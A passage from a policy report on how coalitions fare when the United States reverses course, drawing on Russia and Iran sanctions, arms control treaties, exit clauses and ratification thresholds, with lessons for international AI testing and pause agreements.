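These totals exaggerate how much Europeans are giving up. More than half of the new names are connected with ballistic missile production, and European companies probably had little business left with Russian missile makers. The EU had more difficulty agreeing on measures that hurt Europeans themselves. It recalculates its price cap on Russian oil every six months to follow the market price (Verhelst, 2026, *EU pushes to extend price cap on Russian oil by 6 months*). War in the Middle East had pushed oil prices up by July 2026, so the next recalculation could have raised the cap sharply. Members argued for weeks before they agreed to freeze it at about $44 for a year as part of a weakened package (New Vision, 2026, *EU locks in oil price cap in new round of Russia sanctions*). The final obstacle was Greece, which won an exemption for a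 shipping company that carries liquefied gas from the Russian Arctic.

Unnamed EU officials estimate that the freeze will deny Russia €3.5 billion over the year, according to the Slovenian news report *Ocene EU* (Primorske novice, 2026). The report also confirms that an EU ban on imports of Russian liquefied gas will apply in full from January 2027, although members have now agreed to a one-year exception. Russia still sells energy to the EU, and its deputy prime minister, Alexander Novak, put the value at $21.3 billion so far in 2026, according to a Коммерсантъ headline of 12 October.

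The coalition is therefore intact but partial. On 23 November the European Commission proposed removing about 60 Russian banks from the SWIFT payment-messaging system, listing more than 70 additional ships and banning all tankers with Russian insurance, according to Xinhua's *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026). It also proposed measures against third countries that help Russia evade sanctions. All 27 member governments must agree before the measures take effect, so the final package may be weaker, as the July package was.

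Drezner's theory fits the difference between the wider coalition and its European core. The G7 has no secretariat or court to hold members to a common price cap, and its members now apply different caps. The EU has binding law, a budget and regular meetings of ministers, and its members have kept a single cap. But EU members are also much closer to the war, so the EU's institutions may explain less of the difference than this comparison suggests.

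### Leaving and penalising those who stay

In both the Iranian and Russian cases, the American government stopped supporting a policy its European allies wanted to continue. In the Russian case, it mostly left them alone. They lost American help with enforcement, but European insurers could apply the lower cap without risking their dollar accounts. In the Iranian case, Washington punished companies for doing what their own governments had promised to allow. That punishment is the penalty k in the earlier worked example.

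But a penalty does not always work, since the Europeans defied one in 1982. The most important difference between 1982 and 2018 is probably how much the companies stood to lose. In 1982 Washington could deny a few manufacturers some American technology, and their governments could support them through the dispute. In 2018 it could threaten a company's banking, American sales and American shareholders, and no European government could have compensated hundreds of companies for those losses.

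Sunk costs also mattered. The turbine makers had signed contracts and begun work, so obeying Washington meant writing off money they had already spent, whereas Total had barely started. France could order a factory to ship finished turbines, but no government could realistically order a company to begin a project it expected to lose money on.

The leader's own losses also mattered. American manufacturers lost pipeline orders and complained to Congress. In 2018 few American companies had much business in Iran, apart from some large ones such as Boeing, which lost aircraft orders. Wei's model of sanctions predicts that a leader will be more cautious when third countries can retaliate, and in 1982 Washington also needed its allies' agreement to station new American missiles in Europe.

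For AI, this suggests looking at who has to keep each promise. Government employees do most of the work of a testing institute, and they have no American sales to lose. But companies would have to carry out a compute reporting rule or a pause. Many of them rent computing power from American cloud providers or need chips whose export the United States controls, so they could be in Total's position. A partner government might then remain committed to a rule that its companies no longer followed.

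A blocking statute for AI would probably be no stronger than the one for Iran. It might give a legal excuse to a company that wanted to keep reporting its compute, but it would do little for a company more afraid of losing its chip supply than of a domestic fine.

### Whether partners only follow their own interests

One could object that none of this is evidence of commitment, because the Europeans persisted only where they already wanted to. They defied Washington because they wanted the pipeline, and they kept their sanctions on Russia because it threatens them directly. On this view a coalition adds nothing, and we could predict each partner's response to an American reversal from what it would have done if the United States had never been involved.

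The objection explains a good deal, since none of these cases shows a government making a large sacrifice for years after an American reversal for a purpose it did not share. It is also hard to refute, because we can always infer a government's interests from what it did. A fair test needs evidence of those interests from before the reversal, or from a source other than the decision we want to explain.

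Early and Spice found that EU members were significantly more likely than other countries to profit from trading with a sanctioned state when the EU had not joined the sanctions, and that they largely stopped when it had. The commercial temptation presumably existed in both situations, so the EU's decision seems to have changed what its members did. But part of the difference could be because the EU joined sanctions only when its members cared enough.

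Argentina and Greece are a sharper contrast, because both stood to gain financially from breaking ranks. Argentina could sell grain at a 25% premium, and Greek shipowners could earn money by carrying Russian gas. Argentina's government had been the most reluctant participant, and Drezner thinks it joined only because it believed that everyone else preferred to. It risked little beyond American annoyance when it broke its promise. The other exporters had no means of paying it to stay, and their joint statement set no penalty for leaving. Greece could have blocked the entire July package, but it let the rest pass after accepting an exemption for one company, which kept Greece in the coalition but weakened the rule. Greece depends on the EU for subsidies, trade and much of its security, so a Greek minister has reasons to compromise that are unrelated to Russia.

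Earlier commitments can also change interests. In 2021 Russia supplied about 45% of the EU's imported gas, so any assessment of European interests would have included the cost of replacing it. By 2024 the share had fallen to about 19%, and European governments had built terminals for liquefied gas and signed contracts with other suppliers. Because that money has already been spent, continuing the sanctions costs them much less than starting did. Someone who looked only at 2026 might wrongly conclude that sanctions on Russian gas had always been in Europe's interest.

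The Iranian case is the hardest to reconcile with the objection. European governments wanted to prevent an Iranian bomb, and their companies wanted the trade. Before May 2018 almost every interest we could have listed favoured keeping the deal, and the governments formally stayed in it. Their companies left because Washington had given them a stronger interest in leaving. A prediction based on what Europeans wanted before the reversal would have missed the companies' departure, even though it would have been right about the governments.

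## Arms control after American withdrawals

The main drawback of an arms control treaty is that a government that gives up a weapon stays less secure for as long as a rival keeps it. These treaties are therefore the nearest historical equivalent of a pause on AI development. The United States has left several of them. Some think these exits caused the collapses that followed, by freeing rivals from limits they would otherwise have kept. Others think the bargain had usually failed before the United States left, because the rival had broken it or it no longer suited either side.

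Timing helps to separate these readings. The rival's behaviour should have changed before the exit if the bargain had already failed, and afterwards if the exit caused the failure. But a new missile can take ten years or more to develop, so one that appears soon after an exit was probably begun before it. The effect of an exit also depends on who was restraining whom. When two rivals limit each other, neither has much reason to continue after the other leaves, but the remaining members of a larger agreement may still benefit from one another's restraint.

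### Limits between two rivals

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, because each side expected to answer the other's defences by building more missiles. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001 because he wanted defences against states such as North Korea, not because of Russian cheating. The day after the treaty ended in June 2002, Russia announced that it would no longer observe START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

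The American exit from the ABM Treaty ended START II, which was already in serious trouble. When Russia's parliament approved START II in 2000, it made Russian participation conditional on the ABM Treaty's survival, which is unusually clear evidence that the American exit mattered. But START II had never entered into force, partly because the US Senate had not approved a set of 1997 amendments. Russia also had its own reason to drop the treaty, since putting several warheads on one missile is cheaper than building several missiles.

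No immediate arms race followed. Bush and President Putin had signed a new treaty on strategic warheads a few weeks earlier. Russia's declared total fell from about 5,500 in December 2001 to about 1,500 in early 2011, although the counting rules changed in between. Russia could not afford to replace all its ageing Soviet missiles, so the total would probably have fallen anyway. The United States built 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a full Russian attack.

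Russia's response took longer to appear. Russia began deploying a new land-based missile with multiple warheads in 2010. In 2018 Putin presented several weapons designed to evade missile defences and said the American exit had made them necessary, though he had an obvious interest in blaming Washington. Still, anyone judging the exit after five years would have concluded that it had done almost no harm.

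The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty fits the other reading much better. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. American intelligence officials said the programme began in the mid-2000s, and by early 2019 they believed that Russia had equipped four battalions with the missile. NATO's other members agreed in December 2018 that Russia had violated the treaty, and the United States left in August 2019.

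Russia had broken the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty years before the United States withdrew, but the withdrawal still changed what both countries did. A treaty can hold back some weapons even when one side is violating it, because that side has to hide what it builds. Within three weeks of withdrawing, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned, and in 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines. It acted partly because of China, which had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. Russia declared a moratorium on deploying such missiles wherever the United States had not, but NATO dismissed it because Russia had already deployed one, the 9M729. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine, and in August 2025 it ended its moratorium, citing American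 deployments.

New START expired on schedule on 5 February 2026, without either government withdrawing. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. The treaty permitted only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021. The pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits. In the last full exchange of figures, for September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads and the United States 1,420. The US State Department later judged that Russia had stayed close to the warhead limit through 2024, perhaps exceeding it slightly at times.

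The inspections ended almost six years before the limits did. Each country could still watch the other's silos and bomber bases by satellite, and neither seems to have had a pressing reason to deploy many more warheads.

Putin offered in September 2025 to keep New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington was not interested because it wanted a "better" agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In July Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that Washington had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on missiles and convert some aircraft back to a nuclear role, as Mamrov (2026) reported in *Гатилов*. The report comes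 from Russian state media, and outsiders can hardly check the ambassador's claim without data exchanges. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2023 that both countries could roughly double their deployed warheads by using those in storage.

Nothing has replaced the treaty. In late September 2026, a Kremlin spokesman complained that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no talks on limits (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

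Both readings are partly right about New START. Russia had ended the inspections, but the limits were probably still working, and the United States chose not to extend them because a limit shared only with Russia looks worse as China's arsenal grows. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put that arsenal at about 350 warheads in 2022 and 600 in 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Trump said before the summit that China would stop its buildup only if the United States cut 2,000 weapons.

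### Open Skies without its two largest members

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, lets its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over each other's territory at short notice. The 34 members had made more than 1,500 flights when the first Trump administration announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave. The administration complained that Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia's breakaway regions. European members shared this complaint, but several, including France and Germany, said they regretted the American decision and would stay.

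After the United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but American allies could still photograph Russia and might share the images with Washington. Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not share the images and that it could still fly over American bases in Europe. It did not get the guarantees it wanted, and left the treaty in December 2021.

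This sequence supports the view that the American exit caused Russia's. Russia had obstructed some flights before 2020, but it had hosted and flown many others, and its demands concerned a problem the American exit had created. The main reason for doubt is that Russia invaded Ukraine two months after leaving, so it might have wanted to end flights over its assembling troops even if the United States had stayed.

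President Biden could have tried to rejoin the Open Skies Treaty before Russia's withdrawal became final, but his administration told Russia in May 2021 that it would not. The US Air Force retired its two Open Skies aircraft at about the same time, so a later president who wanted to rejoin would have to pay for new ones. A leading state that leaves an agreement can make its own return more expensive in this way, which gives its partners less reason to wait for it.

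The Open Skies Treaty kept 32 of its 34 members, or 94%, after the United States and Russia withdrew. Those members still meet in Vienna and fly over one another, and Germany has a converted Airbus that it bought for these flights. But most of them are NATO allies with little to hide from each other, and many joined mainly for the flights over Russia. They now gain little from the treaty, though it also places few burdens on them.

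### The nuclear test ban

President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, but the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 in October 1999. The treaty has never entered into force, because nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it. Even so, 179 states have ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). China and France stopped testing in 1996, and the United States, Russia and Britain had stopped earlier. Since India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea has openly tested, most recently in 2017, according to Hall's *30 years later* (2026).

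Strict hegemonic stability theory would not have predicted this. Self-interest probably explains more of it than the treaty does. The United States carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions, so it has the most data and the least to learn from another test. Experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected that if the United States tested again, other countries would too, and would use the chance to catch up. Like the front-runner in the AI race model described earlier, the United States could stop testing because it was ahead.

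Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023, saying that it was matching the American position. It remained a signatory and kept operating its monitoring stations. The US Senate's rejection of the treaty is very unlikely to have been the main cause, since Russia acted 24 years later and during the war in Ukraine.

A bigger challenge came in October 2025, when Trump ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) describes the confusion over whether he meant nuclear explosions, missile tests or the laboratory work that the Department of Energy already does. Putin asked officials for proposals on possible preparations for a Russian test. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon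 states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

The United States has not carried out the threat. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in a September talk, *The CTBT at 30* (2026), that the administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive tests, although he thought it was still exploring how to. On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026)). The experiment imitated one way to muffle an underground nuclear explosion, and American officials suspect China of using this method (Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026)).

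So neither reading of withdrawal describes the test ban well. The large powers kept refraining from tests after the Senate rejected the treaty, so the rejection did not cause a collapse, and the bargain still held. But the United States has only refused to be legally bound; it has not resumed testing. If Losey's experts are right that the moratorium is an assurance game, a single American test could end it, even though 27 years without ratification have not.

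### Landmines and a leader that kept changing its mind

American landmine policy is the closest example in arms control of repeated reversals. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or disturbs them. Clinton declined to sign it, then promised in 1998 that the United States would join by 2006 if the army could find alternatives. Bush abandoned that aim in 2004. Obama confined American use to the Korean peninsula in 2014, and Trump lifted the restriction in 2020. Biden restored it in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in November 2024. In December 2025 Trump's defence secretary rescinded Biden's policy.

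Changes in American policy do not seem to have driven members out of the Mine Ban Convention. It began with 122 signatories and had 165 members by May 2025. None left in the five years after Trump's 2020 reversal. Finland and Poland committed themselves to the ban in 2012, after the United States had stayed outside it for 15 years.

This is a fairly mild test, however. The United States had never been a member, so its reversals took away nothing that members were counting on. It had also hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, whatever its policy at the time. And a member that cleared its own minefields kept the benefit regardless of what the United States decided.

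### Why Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were the first states to leave the Ottawa Treaty, in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty during the war, which Canada, the UN and legal experts say the text does not allow. After these departures the treaty has 162 members, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), so at least two other states must have joined in the meantime.

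All five governments blamed Russia. The *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, published by the Polish Ministry of National Defence in March 2025, said that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased". Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Finland's prime minister said his country faced no immediate military threat but wanted more ways to prepare for a changing security environment.

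These statements do not rule out a second motive, doubt about American protection, because a government that relies on American troops is unlikely to admit such doubt publicly. The timing also seems to point to this motive. The four ministers issued their recommendation less than three weeks after Trump quarreled publicly with President Zelensky and then temporarily halted military aid to Ukraine. In early March, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that a profound change in American policy had put Poland in a more difficult position, and in the same speech he raised the possibility of leaving the mine ban.

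Finland is a better test because its government recorded its view of the purpose of mines long before Trump took office. In 2003 a Finnish working group judged that anti-personnel mines would matter less if defence planners stopped preparing for a large-scale attack. In 2012, the year Finland joined the convention, an official review said there was little threat of large-scale military force. By 2024 the government wanted to be able to fight an extensive war lasting several years. The Finnish Government's *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen om uppsägning av konventionen* (2025), the bill asking parliament to approve the exit, sets out this history. The 2003 reasoning would predict the 2025 decision even if nothing had changed in the United States.

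Doubts about American protection also cannot explain by themselves why Finland left the mine ban. When Finland joined the ban in 2012 and later destroyed its mines, it was outside NATO and had no American guarantee. It left the ban after joining NATO in 2023, when even a doubtful guarantee was more protection than it had in 2012. The danger from Russia had clearly grown over the same period.

Geography also suggests that the threat from Russia, more than doubts about Washington, drove the withdrawals from the Ottawa mine ban treaty. Doubts about Washington should have affected every European member of NATO, but all the states that left border Russia or its ally Belarus. Germany, Romania and the Netherlands stayed. Norway also stayed despite bordering Russia, so proximity alone did not make a government leave. Lithuania had already decided in July 2024, while Biden was US president, to leave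 a separate ban on cluster munitions.

The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) reached a similar view in *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study of why Finland accepted the ban and later brought mines back. The study includes political shifts in the United States among its explanations, but gives most weight to changed assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the invasion of Ukraine. For Poland and the Baltic states, which were in NATO throughout, fear of Russia and doubt about the United States rose together and are harder to separate. The Russian threat was probably the main cause, and doubts about the United States may have brought the decision forward.

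Finland's exit also shows that sunk costs do not always keep a state in a treaty. Finland had destroyed more than a million mines between 2012 and 2015 and spent about €200 million on other weapons, which, according to the bill, could never fully replace the mines. It left once its government thought that every further year without mines made the country less safe. It now plans to buy a million new mines for €100 million, with production starting in 2028, as Zaghloul (2026) reports in *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*.

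A country in an AI pause might likewise leave because a rival outside the pause had become more dangerous, even if US policy had not changed that year.

### Monitoring that partners could run themselves

Washington and Moscow did almost all the verification of their bilateral treaties. They watched each other by satellite and inspected each other's bases, and American or Russian teams carried out all of the more than 300 inspections under New START. European governments had much at stake in the INF Treaty but mostly relied on American intelligence about Russia's 9M729 missile. NATO did not collectively endorse the American charge that Russia had violated the treaty until more than four years after Washington first made it publicly. When a bilateral treaty ends, its inspections end too, and allies have no inspection rights of their own to keep using.

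Open Skies gave smaller members more independence. They could fly their own aircraft, borrow another member's or buy copies of any member's photographs, which was valuable to governments without spy satellites. After 2021 they still had the aircraft, cameras and trained crews, but were no longer allowed to fly over Russia. Commercial satellite images now partly replace those flights.

The test ban has the strongest shared monitoring system. More than 300 stations in about 90 countries detect tremors, underwater sound and low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. A centre in Vienna sends the data to the signatories. The network detected all six North Korean tests. According to the Arms Control Association, it works better than the treaty's negotiators expected, although it is still officially provisional. No single government can switch it off,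 because no country hosts most of the stations and an explosion sends waves through the earth whether or not the state responsible cooperates.

The American rejection still left the network weaker. The treaty allows short-notice inspections of a suspected test site only once it has entered into force. Without such inspections, experts may not be able to tell a very small nuclear test from a chemical explosion or an earthquake. Earlier in 2026 the United States alleged that China had conducted such a test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site, and Washington has used the allegation to justify its own threat to test. The network's data neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

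The network has also never operated without American money. The United States pays more than a fifth of the network's budget and hosts many of its stations. It continued to do both after the Senate vote, although under Bush it stopped funding preparations for inspections. The Ottawa Convention depends less on the United States, because its members report on their own stocks and campaigners check them in a yearly survey, Landmine Monitor, without needing American permission or secret intelligence.

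Early access to an unreleased American AI model is more like an on-site inspection than seismic monitoring, because foreign sensors cannot detect the model and the host has to consent to the access.

Governments can arrange inspections without a treaty in force. In 2023 the head of the US nuclear weapons agency, Jill Hruby, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let each other bring radiation detectors to their underground experiments. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites by October 2026. Such visits would not need Senate approval, but either host could cancel them as easily as Russia stopped the inspections under New START.

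## Treaty clauses and domestic laws that limit the effect of a reversal

Negotiators who expect the leading state to reverse its policy can write an agreement so that a reversal takes longer, has worse consequences for that state, or does less damage to the other members. American lawmakers can also restrict what a president may do alone. Most of these measures guard against formal withdrawal, but few do much about non-enforcement, which is probably the more likely form of reversal for AI.

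### Exit clauses and notice periods

An exit clause lets a state leave a treaty lawfully, usually by writing to the official who keeps the treaty's records. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) lists five kinds found in drafting handbooks. Some clauses let a state leave at any time, some only after a fixed number of years, some only at set intervals and some on a single occasion. Under the fifth kind, a state that ratifies a newer treaty automatically leaves the old one. Other treaties do not mention exit. The most common clause requires only advance notice, and few require reasons. The ABM Treaty did require a departing state to cite "extraordinary events" that had endangered its supreme interests, but let that state judge whether they had occurred.

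Helfer counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. States had left only 191 (3.5%) of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, so a few treaties probably lost many members. Some exits were routine, such as replacing an old labour convention with a new one. The count also omits threats to leave and treaties without an exit clause. It is good evidence that exit is uncommon, but it does not distinguish between kinds of clause, so it cannot show which wording keeps members in.

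Negotiators face a trade-off when they word a treaty's exit clause. Helfer explains that an easy exit insures states against a treaty that turns out badly, so more of them ratify and they may accept deeper obligations. But members may then leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who expect this invest less in meeting their own obligations. A strict clause reduces that risk but deters some states from joining, and may lead others to cheat instead of leaving. The argument is plausible, but Helfer did not measure either effect.

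A notice period can delay a withdrawal long enough for the next government to reverse it quickly, as happened with the Paris Agreement. A member cannot give notice in its first three years, and its exit takes effect a year after the notice. The agreement entered into force four days before the American election of 2016. President Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave, but the exit could not take effect until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. The United States rejoined on 19 February 2021, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, so its absence lasted only 107 days. By 2025 the three-year bar had expired, so the second exit took one year.

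A clause like this protects partners most when a country joins late in a president's term, because the country then has to remain a member for nearly all of the next president's term. If it joins in the first weeks of a term, the four years run out at about the end of that term, and a hostile successor has to wait only for the year's notice.

A state can remain a member of a treaty and do very little. The American exit from the UN climate convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, a year after the notice, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* points out that in 2025, before giving notice, the United States failed to submit a mandatory emissions report. A one-year notice period in an AI testing agreement would give partners time to develop tests that need less access, but they would keep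 their early access during that year only if American developers continued to provide it.

### Temporary escape clauses

An escape clause lets a government suspend an obligation for a while without leaving the agreement. Under world trade rules, for example, a government that temporarily protects an industry from imports may have to lower another trade barrier in return or accept equivalent retaliation.

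*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two countries that first negotiate the penalty for using an escape clause and then set trade policy repeatedly. In each period, an unpredictable political shock makes compliance easier or harder. A government under heavy pressure can break the rules, accept the agreed penalty and return to cooperation in the next period. Its partner does not retaliate because it may need the same clause later.

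An escape clause works only if the penalty for using it is neither too low nor too high. Suppose, for illustration, that complying costs a government $1 billion in a normal year and $15 billion in a crisis, and that its future benefits from the agreement are worth $12 billion. Without an escape clause, it would quit in a crisis, because losing the benefits is better than paying $15 billion. If it could suspend compliance for a penalty of $5 billion, it would pay the penalty and stay in the agreement. With a penalty below $1 billion, it would suspend compliance every year, and with one above $12 billion, it would still quit in a crisis.

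Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. In Fearon's model, described earlier, states bargain longer over terms that will last longer. An escape clause makes the terms less permanent, so each side loses less by accepting a worse deal today.

This result comes from a model that assumes the two countries are identical, so each tolerates the other's use of an escape clause because it expects to need one itself. That assumption fits AI poorly. Britain, for example, would have little use for an escape clause in an agreement about access to American AI models.

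An escape clause could work in a testing agreement. The White House's request in September 2026 to hold models back from British testers was in effect an escape, but with no agreed compensation or time limit. An agreement could allow a delay of, say, 30 days and then require the developer to give testers extra time with the model. An escape clause would work less well in an agreement to pause development, because a state that used it for six months would keep whatever it had learned. Its partners could match that gain only by resuming development themselves.

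### Entry-into-force thresholds

A ratification threshold protects early ratifiers, because the treaty does not bind them until enough other states have joined. It also lets any state whose ratification is needed to meet the threshold keep the treaty from taking effect.

According to United Nations treaty records, the Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only after at least 55 states had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Kyoto Protocol* (1997) gives the official shares: 36.1% for the United States, 17.4% for Russia, 8.5% for Japan and 2.1% for Australia.

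Without the United States, 63.9% remained, 8.9 points more than the protocol needed. Russia could therefore block it alone, because its refusal would have left only 46.5%. Japan's refusal would have left 55.4%, which was still enough. But once Australia also declined to ratify, the margin fell to 6.8 points and Japan could block it too. The American reversal thus gave other governments new bargaining power.

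Japan ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, and UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* describes Russia's ratification as "vital" after the American rejection. Russia used its position in May 2004, when the EU concluded its talks with Russia about joining the World Trade Organization and President Putin said this would help the protocol's chances. Russia ratified in November, and the protocol took effect 90 days later.

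The nuclear test ban treaty has a much stricter rule for taking effect than Kyoto. It names 44 states that had nuclear power or research reactors, and all of them must ratify, so any one can block it. The rule ensures that no nuclear-armed state is bound while a rival is not, but the treaty is still not in effect because nine of the 44 have not ratified. With a threshold like Kyoto's, it might have taken effect without them, though some of its members might then have refused to join.

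A compute-based threshold for an AI treaty would favour the United States even more than Kyoto's threshold did. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute and China has 10%, so any threshold above 28% would give the United States a veto, and any threshold above 18% would require at least one of them to join. Negotiators would also have to decide which year's shares to use. Kyoto used 1990 figures, but AI compute is growing so fast that fixed shares could be badly out of date before a treaty took effect.

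Under the general law of treaties, a treaty usually does not end merely because its membership falls below the number required for it to take effect. An AI pause treaty could add a second threshold that suspended all members' obligations if their combined share of compute fell too low. This would limit partners' losses after an American exit, but one departure could also end the pause for everyone. The case for such a clause is based only on reasoning, without empirical evidence.

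### Trade measures against non-members

Members can also use trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying outside a treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, bars members from trading those chemicals with non-members. A country that refused to join would therefore lose more suppliers and customers as membership grew.

In the earlier worked example, a partner that stayed out received 8 from other countries' efforts and a partner that joined received a net 6. A trade loss of more than 2 for staying out would make joining the better choice and would make leaving later less attractive.

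Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, which fits this reasoning. But the protocol also had a fund to help developing countries comply, and industry found affordable substitutes for many of the chemicals. The case is therefore some evidence that trade measures can work as part of a package, but not of how much they contributed. It also provides little evidence about coping with a reversal, because the United States supported the protocol from the start.

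A coalition without its leading state could sustain such measures only if outsiders needed its market or products more than its members needed those of outsiders. An AI coalition without the United States would struggle to meet that condition. If its members refused to buy American AI services, their own companies would lose access to the most capable models, and the United States could retaliate with tariffs or restrict chip exports. Taiwan could strengthen the coalition by withholding chips, but doing so would damage its own economy, and it depends on the United States for its defence.

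Members might be able to accept the losses from a narrower measure, such as requiring every developer, domestic or foreign, to pass a test before selling to hospitals or government departments. An American developer would lose some business by refusing the test, while members would forgo only the products that failed or went untested, some of which Chinese open models could replace. Even this would work only if the coalition were a large enough customer and Washington did not treat the requirement as a trade barrier.

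### How firmly the United States can bind itself

The United States can make a commitment in several legal forms, which differ in how many people must agree to make it and how many must agree to undo it.

| Form | Who makes it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president, with two-thirds of the Senate | In practice the president, though this is disputed if Congress has forbidden it |
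| Agreement approved by Congress | The president, with majorities in both houses | Disputed, but only Congress can repeal the related statutes |
| Executive agreement | The president alone | Any later president |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Congress, though a president may enforce it weakly |
| Informal pledge | A president, an agency or a company | Whoever made it, at any time |

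The US Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. In the nineteenth century, presidents and Congress usually shared the decision to end a treaty, as the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) recounts. A president acting alone first ended treaty provisions in 1899. This became the normal practice during the twentieth century, so the United States can leave a treaty much more easily than it can enter one.

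President Obama joined the Paris Agreement as an executive agreement without seeking Senate approval, so later presidents could leave and rejoin without it too. In *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, Nevitt and Patel (2026) blame this freedom for a "climate whiplash" that leaves other countries unable to rely on American commitments.

Hathaway (2008) argues that agreements approved by both houses of Congress are more reliable than treaties. One reason to expect this is that a president cannot repeal a statute alone. A law that funded joint testing or gave allies easier access to American chips would remain in force after a president left the related agreement. A hostile president could still delay the funding or interpret the law narrowly.

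Domestic support may matter as much as legal form to how long a treaty lasts. Nzelibe (*The Breakdown of International Treaties*, 2018) argues that treaties last longer when they passed only after a hard political fight, because the interest groups that won the fight will defend them. Trade agreements had such defenders, whereas many investment treaties passed with little opposition and later lost members. The UN climate convention also fits this pattern, since the Senate approved it in 1992 without opposition.

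Nzelibe's evidence consists of selected cases, which can also be explained another way. A country that abandons a trade agreement can expect its partners to raise tariffs in return, while a rich country usually has no equivalent way to punish a poorer one that leaves an investment treaty. Fear of retaliation could therefore account for much of the difference. American obstruction of the World Trade Organization's appeal system also shows that trade agreements are less secure than they looked.

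### The 2023 law on leaving NATO

In 2023 Congress passed the first law to forbid a president to withdraw from a treaty unilaterally. The president may not suspend or end American membership of NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The law also bars spending on an unauthorised withdrawal and requires 180 days' notice to congressional committees. Marco Rubio, later Trump's secretary of state, sponsored it as a senator. When Trump threatened to leave the alliance in April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Sponsored Law Now Blocking Trump From Exiting NATO* (2026) called the law "a major obstacle".

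Domestic laws that restrict treaty withdrawal may be weaker than they look. In 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, said that Congress could not restrict a president's power to leave treaties. The office was defending the administration's withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which ignored a law requiring 120 days' notice to Congress. Congress took no formal action in response. The opinion does not bind courts, but according to the Congressional Research Service the executive branch has not withdrawn it.

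A challenger would also have to persuade a court to hear the case. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to President Carter's ending of a defence treaty with Taiwan. Four justices called it a political question, and a fifth said that Congress had not yet formally opposed the president. The 2023 law removes the last objection, and a 2012 ruling suggests that courts should decide whether a president may disobey a statute.

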